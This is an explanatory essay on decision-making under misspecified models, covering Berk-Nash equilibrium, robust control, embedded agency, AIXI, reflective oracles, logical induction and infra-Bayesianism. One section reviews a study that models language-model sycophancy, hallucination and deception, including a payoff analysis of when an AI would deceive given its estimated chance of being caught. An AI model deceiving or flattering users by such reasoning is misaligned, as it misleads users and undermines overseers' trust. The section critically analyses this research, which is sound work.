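She would leave the right price, $5.25, even if she started there. She sells 21 units at that price, infers an intercept of 31.5 and raises the price to about $7.88. She then sells 10.5 units when she expected 15.75, lowers her estimate of the intercept, and gradually settles at $7. No line with a slope of −2 fits these early sales, but she only updates the intercept, and once the price has settled, new sales agree with her line.

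Trying other prices does not help her either. If she charged $6 every second day, the best-fitting intercept would rise from 28 to 29, and she would conclude that the best price was $7.25, even further from the true best price of $5.25. A seller who was also unsure of the slope could learn it from the same trials, because her problem would be one of identifiability, which new evidence can fix.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe a worker who overrates her ability. Her output is her ability plus her effort, multiplied by a rate of return. Suppose her ability is 1, she is certain it is 2.5, the true return is 3, and effort e costs her e²/2. Her best effort is 3, but she settles on 2. Her output is then (1 + 2) × 3 = 9, which matches what she expects because she believes the return is only 2, and (2.5 + 2) × 2 is also 9. She blames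 a low return for results that are due to her own ability, so she works too little.

A wrong model does not always lead to bad decisions. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker's tax rate rises with her income, but she believes the rate on each extra dollar is constant. If she takes her average rate to be the rate on an extra dollar, she underestimates the tax on extra work and works too much. If she instead fits a straight line with a free intercept to her income and tax, the slope is right on average for the incomes she earns, and she works the best amount. The shop owner does badly because her decision depends on the slope, which she cannot learn.

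### Prices that never settle

In this version, the shop can charge only $2 or $10, and true average sales at those prices are still 34 and 2. The owner now learns both the intercept and the slope, but she considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5, so the true line is again outside her class.

The seller can't settle on either price. If she always charges $2, the only line in her class that fits her sales is 40 − 3p. It predicts that she would sell 10 units at $10, for revenue of $100 instead of $68, so she switches. At $10 she sells only 2 units, for revenue of $20. If she stayed there, every line in her class that fit her sales would predict revenue of more than $50 at $2, so she switches back.

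Esponda and Pouzo, who credit Nyarko (1991) with an earlier example of this kind, find one equilibrium, in which she charges $10 one time in 36. Her best-fitting line is then 40 − (10/3)p, which predicts about $67 from either price, so the two look equally good to her. She switches between the prices without randomizing, and 1 in 36 is the long-run frequency of $10. Whether her behaviour approaches that frequency is a separate question. In this equilibrium her model does not match the data, since it overestimates sales at $10 by more than a factor of three. She keeps it because no other model in her class fits better.

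### Flattery, false answers and deception

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It argues that some of their familiar faults are rational behaviour under a wrong model of the world, and that changing the rewards may therefore not remove them.

Their first subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The AI either agrees with a false statement or corrects it, and then gets approval or not. Let s be the true chance of approval for agreeing and h the true chance for correcting. The AI's hypotheses all have the form "agreeing wins approval with probability θ, and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ". It therefore can't represent a user who likes both, or neither. If the AI agrees a share π of the time, its best-fitting hypothesis is

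θ = πs + (1 − π)(1 − h),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above one half.

Suppose s = 0.6 and h = 0.9. An AI that always agrees wins approval 60 per cent of the time, concludes that correcting would win it only 40 per cent of the time, and so keeps agreeing. An AI that always corrects wins approval 90 per cent of the time, concludes that agreeing would win it only 10 per cent of the time, and so keeps correcting. Both are in equilibrium, and the data each one sees fit its belief perfectly.

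If s = 0.2 and h = 0.4, each action makes the other look better, and the AI switches back and forth. To cover such cases, Xu and colleagues use a looser concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. Leaving aside rates of exactly one half, their results are:

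| True approval rates | AI with the wrong model | AI that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above ½, correcting below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Correcting above ½, agreeing below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above ½ | Either can last | Takes the action with the higher rate |
| Both below ½ | Switches between them | Takes the action with the higher rate |

Xu and colleagues reuse this mathematics for hallucination, meaning confident false statements. They replace agreement with a fluent false answer and correction with a truthful one, and acknowledge that this adds no new theorem.

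In the deception model, honesty always gives the AI a reward of 10, while deception gives 100 if it succeeds and −100 if somebody catches it. Deception therefore has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. The AI considers only an interval of possible values for that chance. If the whole interval is below 0.45, the AI deceives forever, however often it is caught. If the whole interval is above 0.45, it never deceives, even when it would not be caught.

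In the remaining case, the interval includes values on both sides of 0.45. Xu and colleagues call the result "brittle alignment", because an honest AI collects no evidence about the risk and an optimistic belief would justify deception. But their theorem shows only that this method cannot rule out deception. If the true risk is above 0.45, a Bayesian agent that kept deceiving would learn from being caught that the risk was too high, and would then stop and stay honest because it remembered that evidence.

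### Whether the experiments test the theory

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. The prompt included a record of each model's last ten choices and results, and the models learned only from this record, without retraining.

In the first experiment, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a random score of 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 depended on its choice. The researchers prompted the model to maximise this "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the record for what earned it. They tried 100 combinations of the two probabilities, running each ten times for 50 steps, and measured behaviour over the last ten steps of each run.

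The results resembled the table. The models mostly corrected the user when only correction usually scored, and mostly agreed when only agreement did. When both usually scored, how often the models agreed varied widely between runs. They switched between the two most often when both usually failed.

A much simpler rule that involves no beliefs would produce the same pattern. It repeats the last action if that action scored 1 and switches if it scored 0. If both actions score 10 per cent of the time, the rule switches on 90 per cent of steps. If both score 90 per cent of the time, it switches on 10 per cent, so many runs spend their last ten steps on a single action. If correcting scores 90 per cent of the time and agreeing 10 per cent, it corrects 90 per cent of the time.

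Xu and colleagues compare their theory with an agent that already knows both probabilities, and say the data definitively rule out such standard models. But evidence against that agent isn't evidence for a misspecified one, because a learner with a correct hypothesis class can also get stuck on agreeing if it starts with a low estimate for correcting and never tries it.

The theory's distinctive claim is that approval for agreeing lowers the AI's estimate of the score for correcting. The researchers could have tested this by asking the models to predict the score of the action they had not taken, but measured only actions. They also did not check their assumption that training has taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement.

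The second experiment used the deception payoffs, with actions called "exploit" and "report" and 11 levels of true risk. The researchers set the models' beliefs through the prompt. They told the overconfident agent that the risk was below 10 per cent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It chose "exploit" almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught. They told the pessimistic agent that the risk was above 90 per cent and that safety was its highest priority, and it almost never chose "exploit".

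These results show that the models followed their instructions. They are consistent with the theorem, but they do not show that a model trained in the ordinary way has a belief it cannot revise. The pessimistic prompt changed the agent's goal as well as its belief, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

A third agent had to estimate the risk from its record and keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. It exploited less as the risk rose, but often still exploited somewhat when the risk was above 45 per cent. Xu and colleagues interpret this as brittle alignment. The shortness of the record may also explain it, because after ten honest steps the record contains no failures to deter the agent.

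### What a designer can do with the prediction

If an AI has the wrong model that Xu and colleagues describe, and always agrees when s = 0.6 and h = 0.9, raising the approval for corrections to 100 per cent changes nothing, because the AI never corrects anyone and so never receives it. More of the data it already gets would only strengthen its original belief. Lowering the approval for agreement to 40 per cent makes it switch to correcting and keep correcting.

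Xu and colleagues prefer to limit the AI's hypotheses, through its architecture or training data, so that no belief it can form makes an unsafe action look worthwhile. They define a system as safe if no unsafe action is rationalizable for it. They criticise Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal because it would prove safety relative to a world model that may be wrong.

Their own definition has a similar weakness, because the analyst generally needs to know the true distribution of outcomes, the AI's hypothesis class and its utility function to work out which actions are rationalizable. In the deception model, the analyst doesn't need to know the true risk if the hypothesis class is pessimistic enough, but the result still depends on the payoffs. An AI that puts the risk between 50 and 90 per cent is honest when the payoff from successful deception is 100. If the payoff is 300, the break-even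 risk rises to 72.5 per cent and deception is rationalizable again.

### Deciding with a model that may be wrong

Berk-Nash equilibrium describes agents that never doubt their model. Esponda and Pouzo state this as an assumption and leave to other work the question of how an agent should decide if it knows its model is only an approximation. Economists took one answer to that question from control engineering. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006), the decision-maker starts from an approximating model and fears that the data come from a distortion of it. KL divergence limits how large a distortion the decision-maker considers. The paper relates this approach to max-min expected utility, which ranks options by their worst expected utility over a set of distributions.

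One version, known as multiplier preferences, charges a penalty for distortion. With λ for the size of the penalty, the formula in the lecture notes *Entropy Penalization* gives an option f the value

V(f) = min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + λ · KL(P ‖ P₀) }.

P₀ is the approximating model, u is utility, and P ranges over alternative distributions. An imaginary opponent chooses P to hurt the decision-maker as much as possible, but incurs a penalty for moving away from P₀. When λ is small, even large distortions carry little penalty, so the decision-maker is cautious.

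Suppose the shop owner with the fixed slope uses this rule, and the noise in her sales is a bell curve with variance 1. Lowering her expected sales by w units costs the opponent λw²/2 and costs her pw dollars, so the opponent chooses w = p/λ. Her value for a price p becomes

p(a − 2p) − p²/(2λ).

She now prices as if demand were steeper than she believes. If λ is 0.5 and she fits the intercept as before, she settles at $5.25, which is the right price. If λ is 0.1, she settles at about $2.63 and earns $83 a day, less than she earned without caution. If she had instead thought demand was steeper than it is, her price would already have been too low, and caution would have lowered it further.

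The rule therefore still depends on a good choice of P₀ and λ. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (Hansen and Sargent, 2016) lists the penalty as a free parameter. The choice of P₀ matters most for events to which it gives zero probability, because the penalty for giving such an event any positive probability is infinite. An AI whose approximating model gives zero probability to being caught will ignore that possibility, whatever the value of λ.

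In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use statistical detection theory to decide how much misspecification to fear, given the data already collected. λ can then be based on evidence, since a large distortion would probably have shown up in a long record. But the shop owner's record at $7 fits every possible slope equally well once the intercept adjusts, so she cannot use it to judge how wrong her slope might be.

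## Embedded agency and why the world may not fit in the agent's model

The shop owner could have fixed the mistake with a larger hypothesis class that allowed other slopes. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this fix eventually fails for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can change herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and say that nearly all of the best current theories of rational agency describe such agents.

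### Why an exact model may not fit

If a world consists of 30 on-off switches and 10 of them are the agent's memory, the world has about a billion possible states but the memory has only 1,024. The agent therefore can't record the exact state of the world, let alone keep a list of possible states with a weight for each. A complete model would also have to include the agent's own 10 switches, and recording those would fill the memory, leaving no room for the other 20.

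A short description can determine a large world, so an agent's memory might have room for a correct model even of a world much larger than itself. For example, it might have room for the rule if all 30 switches follow a simple one from a simple starting position. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. In one sense, the truth would then be in the agent's hypothesis class. But the agent could not calculate the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, which Bayes's rule requires.

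Another difficulty is that the world may react to the model. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who must map the final route of a road under construction, where the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Looking more carefully can correct mistakes in a map of a coastline, but it cannot help here because the builders will make any map false.

### AIXI and the Solomonoff prior

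AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, uses a very large hypothesis class. At each step, it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

The weights come from the Solomonoff prior. To draw a world from this prior, a universal Turing machine, which is a simple computer that can run any program, reads an endless tape of coin flips as a program. Each program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight. Some programs use the remaining flips for randomness, so the prior also covers worlds governed by chance.

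By the log-loss bound, AIXI's total loss exceeds that of any predictor with an ℓ-bit program by at most ℓ ln 2 nats. For a 1,000-bit program, the gap is at most about 693 nats, no matter how long the sequence of observations is.

The bound holds even if no program generates the data. One example is a sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no program can compute all these digits, so the true source of the sequence is outside AIXI's class, but AIXI still predicts the digits almost as well as any program could. The bound on its predictions requires only that the rival predictors be computable. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant say that we should not necessarily think of AIXI as assuming a computable world.

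### Good predictions without good actions

The log-loss bound applies to forecasts of what happened. To choose an action, an agent also needs forecasts of what would happen if it acted differently, and its data do not test those.

Demski and Garrabrant cite two optimality results for AIXI's actions, and both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, but this is little more than the definition of AIXI. The second is for a modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling. It draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This agent eventually acts well in any environment that a program with access to random numbers can produce.

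Without the modification, a Bayesian agent can keep acting badly even if its prior includes the truth. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a round if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In their example, neither player knows the rules or even that it has an opponent. The first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first therefore wins two thirds of the rounds, although either player could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern.

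Neither player leaves its routine, because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which assigns a high probability to worlds where leaving brings zero reward forever. If the second player puts that probability at 99 per cent, it values leaving at no more than 0.01 a round, compared with 0.33 for carrying on. It therefore stays, and so never learns that leaving is harmless. Cohen and Hutter intentionally use much the same mechanism to make their pessimistic agent avoid unprecedented events.

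Thompson sampling gets an agent out of such a routine because the agent sometimes samples a hypothesis under which leaving leads to more reward. It is asymptotically optimal, but this standard compares the agent's future reward only with the best reward still available. After an irreversible disaster, all policies may do equally badly, so an agent that caused the disaster can still count as optimal.

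AIXI is also a poor model of an embedded agent because no program can compute it, so a world that contains AIXI is not among the computable worlds that AIXI considers. Demski and Garrabrant worry less that the real world might be uncomputable than that the theory defines intelligence by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They mention an alternative by Orseau and Ring (2012) that puts the agent inside its world but defines the agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer outside the world who chooses which agent to put in.

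### Games in which nobody can predict correctly

In a game, realizability can be inconsistent as well as unrealistic. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers matching pennies between two deterministic programs that have unlimited computing power and know each other's source code. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each can predict the other. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts that and plays tails too, so the second should have played heads. No pair of moves is consistent with both players predicting correctly and trying to win.

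The two programs also can't find the answer by running each other's code, because each would be running the other and neither would ever finish. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts, would not help. A player that uses the oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle can't in general predict it.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. In the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half. Demski and Garrabrant object that this works by telling the players what the world looks like, when the aim is to model agents that learn about it. Game theory also requires a list of players and treats them differently from everything else in the world, although people and computers are physical objects like any other.

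A larger class of strategies can make the problem worse. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their class contains strategies that cooperate until a set time, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever weights a Bayesian player gives these strategies, its best reply is also in the class, so the class contains a grain of truth.

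If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the class loses this property. A patient player who may be facing tit-for-tat can gain, for example, by offering to cooperate again after a round in which both defected, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this. Adding the hypothesis has changed what a rational player would do, so the class now needs to contain that behaviour too.

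### How reflective oracles remove the contradiction

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve the contradiction with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle with a program M and a probability p. The oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. M may itself query the oracle, even about M.

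Randomizing lets the oracle avoid a version of the liar paradox that this last feature seems to invite. Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returns 1, M always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If it always returns 0, M always outputs 1, and the answer is also wrong. But if it returns each answer half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may randomize in that case, so there is no contradiction.

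An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₁ and u₀ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half and takes the action whose number the oracle returns.

In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and let heads be action 1. The formula gives y for the first player and 1 − x for the second. The oracle therefore makes the first player choose heads if y is above one half and tails if it is below, and makes the second player choose tails if x is above one half and heads if it is below. These conditions are consistent only if x and y are both one half, which is the Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in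 any game where the players move once, at the same time, the oracle's answers about the players' choices are consistent exactly when those choices form a Nash equilibrium. The theory no longer needs a separate list of players, because each agent is a program in the other's environment.

When a game has several equilibria, the reflective oracle determines which one the agents play. For example, if two drivers can both keep left or both keep right, they will both keep left under one oracle and both keep right under another. Drivers who consulted different oracles could choose different sides and collide.

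### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues build their large class from every environment that a probabilistic program can produce with access to one fixed reflective oracle. If a program might run forever and leave some probability unassigned, the oracle assigns the rest. The Bayesian mixture over the class is also a program of this kind, and every environment in the class has an optimal policy that such a program can compute. A world that contains other Bayesian agents that use the same class therefore belongs to the class. Leike writes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that an agent keeps its grain of truth even if the other agents are as powerful as it is.

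*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* corrects part of this account. According to the paper, Leike and colleagues concentrated on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. The 2025 paper proves that in a known, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with this class eventually play almost as they would in a near-equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

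The paper also has to explain why earlier impossibility results do not apply. Foster and Young (2001), for example, change the payoffs in a game such as matching pennies by small random amounts. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and after the change an exact tie has probability zero. Players who do not randomize either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit what they predict. The paper replies that the new class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. The solution is therefore consistent, but in matching pennies it relies on an exact tie that real players, who can only estimate payoffs roughly, could hardly count on.

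No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show how to approximate one. Their algorithm builds a partial oracle in stages. At stage k, the partial oracle covers the first k queries and gives each a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). The algorithm runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check that the answers are consistent so far. If they are, it extends the partial oracle to one more query, and if no extension works, it goes back and tries a different partial oracle. Each stage offers only finitely many choices, so every answer eventually settles. But nobody can tell when an answer has settled, so an agent that stops the calculation early does not know how wrong the answer may be.

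Reflective oracles keep the realizability assumption and make it consistent in games, but they rely on the strong assumptions that every agent has unlimited computing power and that all agents use the same oracle. The 2025 paper argues that reflective oracles are a distantly plausible model of people because any real chain of mutual reasoning must stop, but that the assumption of a common oracle is hard to justify. It suggests that this assumption may be more reasonable for members of one culture or for parts of a single mind.

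### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent with unlimited computing power knows all the consequences of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. The laws of probability require this even of an agent that hasn't done the calculations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A Bayesian must be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement that implies it, so at least as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

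An embedded agent has to reason before it knows such consequences, and here realizability fails. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis. As an agent with such a prior updates on one proved theorem after another, its beliefs swing wildly, much like those of the agent betting on a fair coin. The betting agent's designer could have fixed this by adding the missing hypothesis, but no designer can do so for mathematics, because no correct hypothesis is computable.

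Logical induction is a standard of good belief for such reasoners. Each day, a reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollars for a share in every sentence of a formal language, while a slow deductive process proves theorems one by one. A share is worth a dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner meets the standard if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if a program can compute it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

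For example, suppose the reasoner always priced the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents. A simple program could sell a share for each n. If one digit in ten is a 7, the program would pay out a dollar on a tenth of the shares and earn an average of 5 cents per share. By keeping its bets small relative to its funds, it could profit without limit. A reasoner that meets the standard must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, and it can do so for digits that nobody has had time to calculate.

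Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard, and they prove that any reasoner that meets it has several useful properties:

- In the limit, its beliefs are logically consistent.
- It learns to predict many patterns in mathematics long before the deductive process can confirm them. For instance, if a program only ever produces outputs within a certain range, the reasoner learns this without waiting for each output.
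- It learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.
- It comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that such a reasoner can also learn from ordinary observations if it has enough time to think. In the limit, it predicts at least as well as the Solomonoff prior, up to a constant.

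Like the log-loss bound, the logical induction criterion is relative. It avoids assuming realizability because it compares the reasoner with all efficient traders, none of which needs a correct theory of mathematics. The traditional "Dutch book" argument for Bayesian beliefs requires that no set of bets can guarantee the agent a loss. Only a reasoner that knew every consequence of its beliefs could meet that requirement, so logical induction limits the bets to those a program can find quickly.

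The guarantees are weak in practice because they hold in the limit or with poor bounds on how long the reasoner takes to reach them. The algorithm also uses its computing resources inefficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical and say it is not a decision-making algorithm, since it does not choose what to think about.

### A true belief that leads to a bad choice

An embedded agent needs more than good beliefs to choose well, because its own action is one of the facts it has beliefs about. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take $5 or $10. It knows its own source code and its world's source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise, it takes 10.

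With enough time to search, this agent always takes 5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes 5 and gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
2. The second half of P is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the agent does not take 10.
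3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes 5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, and its model of the world is exactly right. Its mistake is to infer what would happen if it took 10 from the statement about taking 10, which is true only because the agent does not take 10.

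The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities. An agent that is certain it won't take 10 gives that action probability zero, so calculating the expected reward of taking 10 requires dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty about its hardware would avoid this, but the agent might then be estimating what happens when it malfunctions. Demski and Garrabrant's list of open problems includes how an agent should reason about actions it can prove it won't take.

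### Whether an ideal agent is a useful approximation

Nobody will ever run AIXI or a reflective oracle, but an idealised theory can still be informative. Fallenstein and colleagues defend the perfect Bayesian reasoner as a first approximation that supports much work in statistics, economics and computer science. Demski and Garrabrant agree that a theory does not have to be runnable, and they do not require the answers to their own questions to be runnable either. They imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would take too long to compute, and they side with the theorist.

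They object that AIXI leaves out what they want to understand. They accept that it can teach us about agents that do something close to Bayesian updating over a class of hypotheses that is close to good enough, but they say that embedded agents also face problems that are "different in kind".

Self-reference is the strongest reason to think that the world may not fit in an agent's model. Two deterministic players of matching pennies cannot both predict each other correctly, however much computing power they have. The argument from the world's size is weaker, because a small agent might do well with an approximate model. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant, for example, helped people even though it modelled them imperfectly. But Skalse and Abate found that a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can reverse an inferred preference. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on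 what the agent uses it for, and the embedded-agency argument includes no general test for this.

An agent smaller than its world has to think in terms of tables and chairs instead of atoms, and it may need several models of the same world at different levels of detail. Bayes's rule determines how to shift weight between hypotheses, but not when to switch to a more detailed model or how to translate between models that partly contradict each other.

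This matters for an agent's goals. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models. If a robot's reward depends on whether a house is standing and its new theory of physics mentions only particles, the robot needs a way to identify the house in terms of particles. They call this an ontological crisis. Assistance games leave this problem out because the reward function is defined over a fixed set of world states.

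### Trained neural networks

A sceptic might doubt that any of this applies to trained neural networks, and argue that embedded agency describes the difficulties of a kind of machine that nobody builds. A language model has no explicit prior or list of possible worlds, and it does not choose its words by searching for proofs. Developers usually fix its parameters before people use it. Within a single conversation, its inputs and outputs are about as clearly defined as Alexei's screen and controller.

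One reply is that this clear boundary disappears over a longer period, because people act on what a language model tells them and developers can train later models on conversations with earlier ones. The process that generates the training data then includes the models. That process is far larger than any network, so a guarantee that requires the network to represent the process exactly does not apply, whether or not the network is Bayesian.

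Some existing reinforcement learning systems plan by searching a large tree of possible actions, then train a network to imitate the results and use it to narrow later searches. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes an idealised agent called Self-AIXI as an extreme case of this approach. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of planning them, and chooses its next action based on those predictions. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but did not construct such a class. The 2025 paper uses a reflective oracle to construct one. Assuming a common oracle is easier to defend here, because a single agent can use the same oracle to model itself and its environment.

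Even if trained networks are embedded agents, the theory may predict little about them. A network can work well even when the guarantee does not cover it, and a language model's false statement may result from a gap in its training data rather than from self-reference or the size of the world. Reflective oracles and logical induction set standards for ideal reasoners, but neither provides a way to measure how far a particular network falls short of them. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of belief for embedded agents with foundations as strong as Bayesian theory provides for dualistic agents. Infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses can leave parts of the world undescribed, is one attempt at such a theory.

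## How infra-Bayesianism represents a world it cannot fully describe

Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is 0. A machine with more computing power than the agent produces the even-numbered bits. It computes the agent's forecast for each one and outputs whichever value the agent thought less likely. No rule that the agent can compute predicts these bits. A different prior would not help, because the machine would respond to the new forecasts too, but the odd-numbered bits are still perfectly predictable.

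A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every bit, so it cannot describe the odd bits and leave the even ones unspecified. As a result, an agent can fail to learn the pattern in the odd bits even when one of its hypotheses predicts them well. Suppose it has two hypotheses. The first gives each odd bit a 99 per cent chance of being 0 and each even bit a 99 per cent chance of being 1. The second treats every bit as a fair coin flip. If every odd bit turns out to be 0 and half of the even bits turn out to be 1, the first hypothesis has an average log loss of about 2.32 nats per pair of bits, nearly all of it from the even ones, while the second has a log loss of 1.39. The posterior therefore concentrates on the second hypothesis, and the agent gives each odd bit about a 50 per cent chance of being 0.

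A designer could add a third hypothesis, with zeros in the odd places and fair coin flips in the even ones. The agent would then learn the odd bits, but it would also consider 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next even bit is 1. If somebody sells such tickets for 45 cents, the agent buys every time. A machine that predicts these purchases can produce a 0 in every even place, and the third hypothesis still fits better than the other two.

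In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed a theory in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution. For the bit sequence, the agent can use the set of all distributions under which every odd bit is 0. Some members make the even bits fair coin flips, some make them all 1, and one assigns probability 1 to the sequence that actually occurs. The agent cannot compute that last distribution, but it can describe the set containing it in one line.

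Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, as Brittany Gelb explains in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. This AI alignment research programme uses the mathematics of learning to look for guarantees about intelligent agents. Kosoy and Appel note that learning theory already has good results for predictors whose hypothesis class omits the truth, but they found few for reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions affect what happens next.

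### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them, and closed means the set contains its limit points. The odd-bits set meets both conditions. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the members of a credal set, meaning it assigns them no probabilities.

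Without such probabilities, the agent cannot average over the members. It uses the lower expectation, the smallest expected value that any member of the set Ψ gives to a reward f:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

A ticket that pays a dollar if the third bit is 0 has a lower expectation of one dollar. A ticket that pays a dollar if the fourth bit is 0 has a lower expectation of zero, because some member of the set makes that bit 1. A ticket that pays a dollar if the fourth bit is 1 also has a lower expectation of zero. But the two fourth-bit tickets together have a lower expectation of one dollar, since one of them must pay. Under a single distribution, the expectation of the pair would be the sum of the separate expectations.

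Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. It will pay up to a dollar for a ticket on an odd bit and refuse the 45-cent tickets on even bits, so the machine cannot exploit it. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for an imaginary opponent who picks the worst member of the set. If the even bits are harmless, the agent misses some profitable bets, but its expected payoff is still at least the policy's lower expectation.

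When the agent's actions affect the outcome, a hypothesis must include a credal set for each action. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. But the robot has only a set of probability distributions for the people in the house, whose behaviour may depend on their past dealings with it in ways that are hard to predict.

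### How conditioning can undo a plan

The agent also has to learn from observations. One standard method is to apply Bayes's rule to each distribution in the set separately, as *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) does. Kosoy and Appel reject this method for an agent that follows the maximin rule, and use a game to explain why.

Somebody flips a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and then says "heads" or "tails". Its reward depends on which of two rules is in force, and it has Knightian uncertainty about the rule. These are the rewards, with one of Kosoy and Appel's zeros raised to 0.1 to make the conflict sharper:

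| Coin | Agent says | Copy rule | Reverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "heads" | 1 | 0.1 |
| Heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the flip, the agent compares plans. If it always says "tails", it expects 0.5 under the copy rule and 0.75 under the reverse rule, so the lower expectation is 0.5. If it says whatever the coin shows, it expects 1 under the copy rule but only 0.3 under the reverse rule. The two remaining plans are worth 0.3 and 0. The best plan is therefore always to say "tails". (A randomised plan could do better, but Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic ones. They argue that an embedded agent cannot count on a source of random numbers that the rest of the world can neither read nor bias.)

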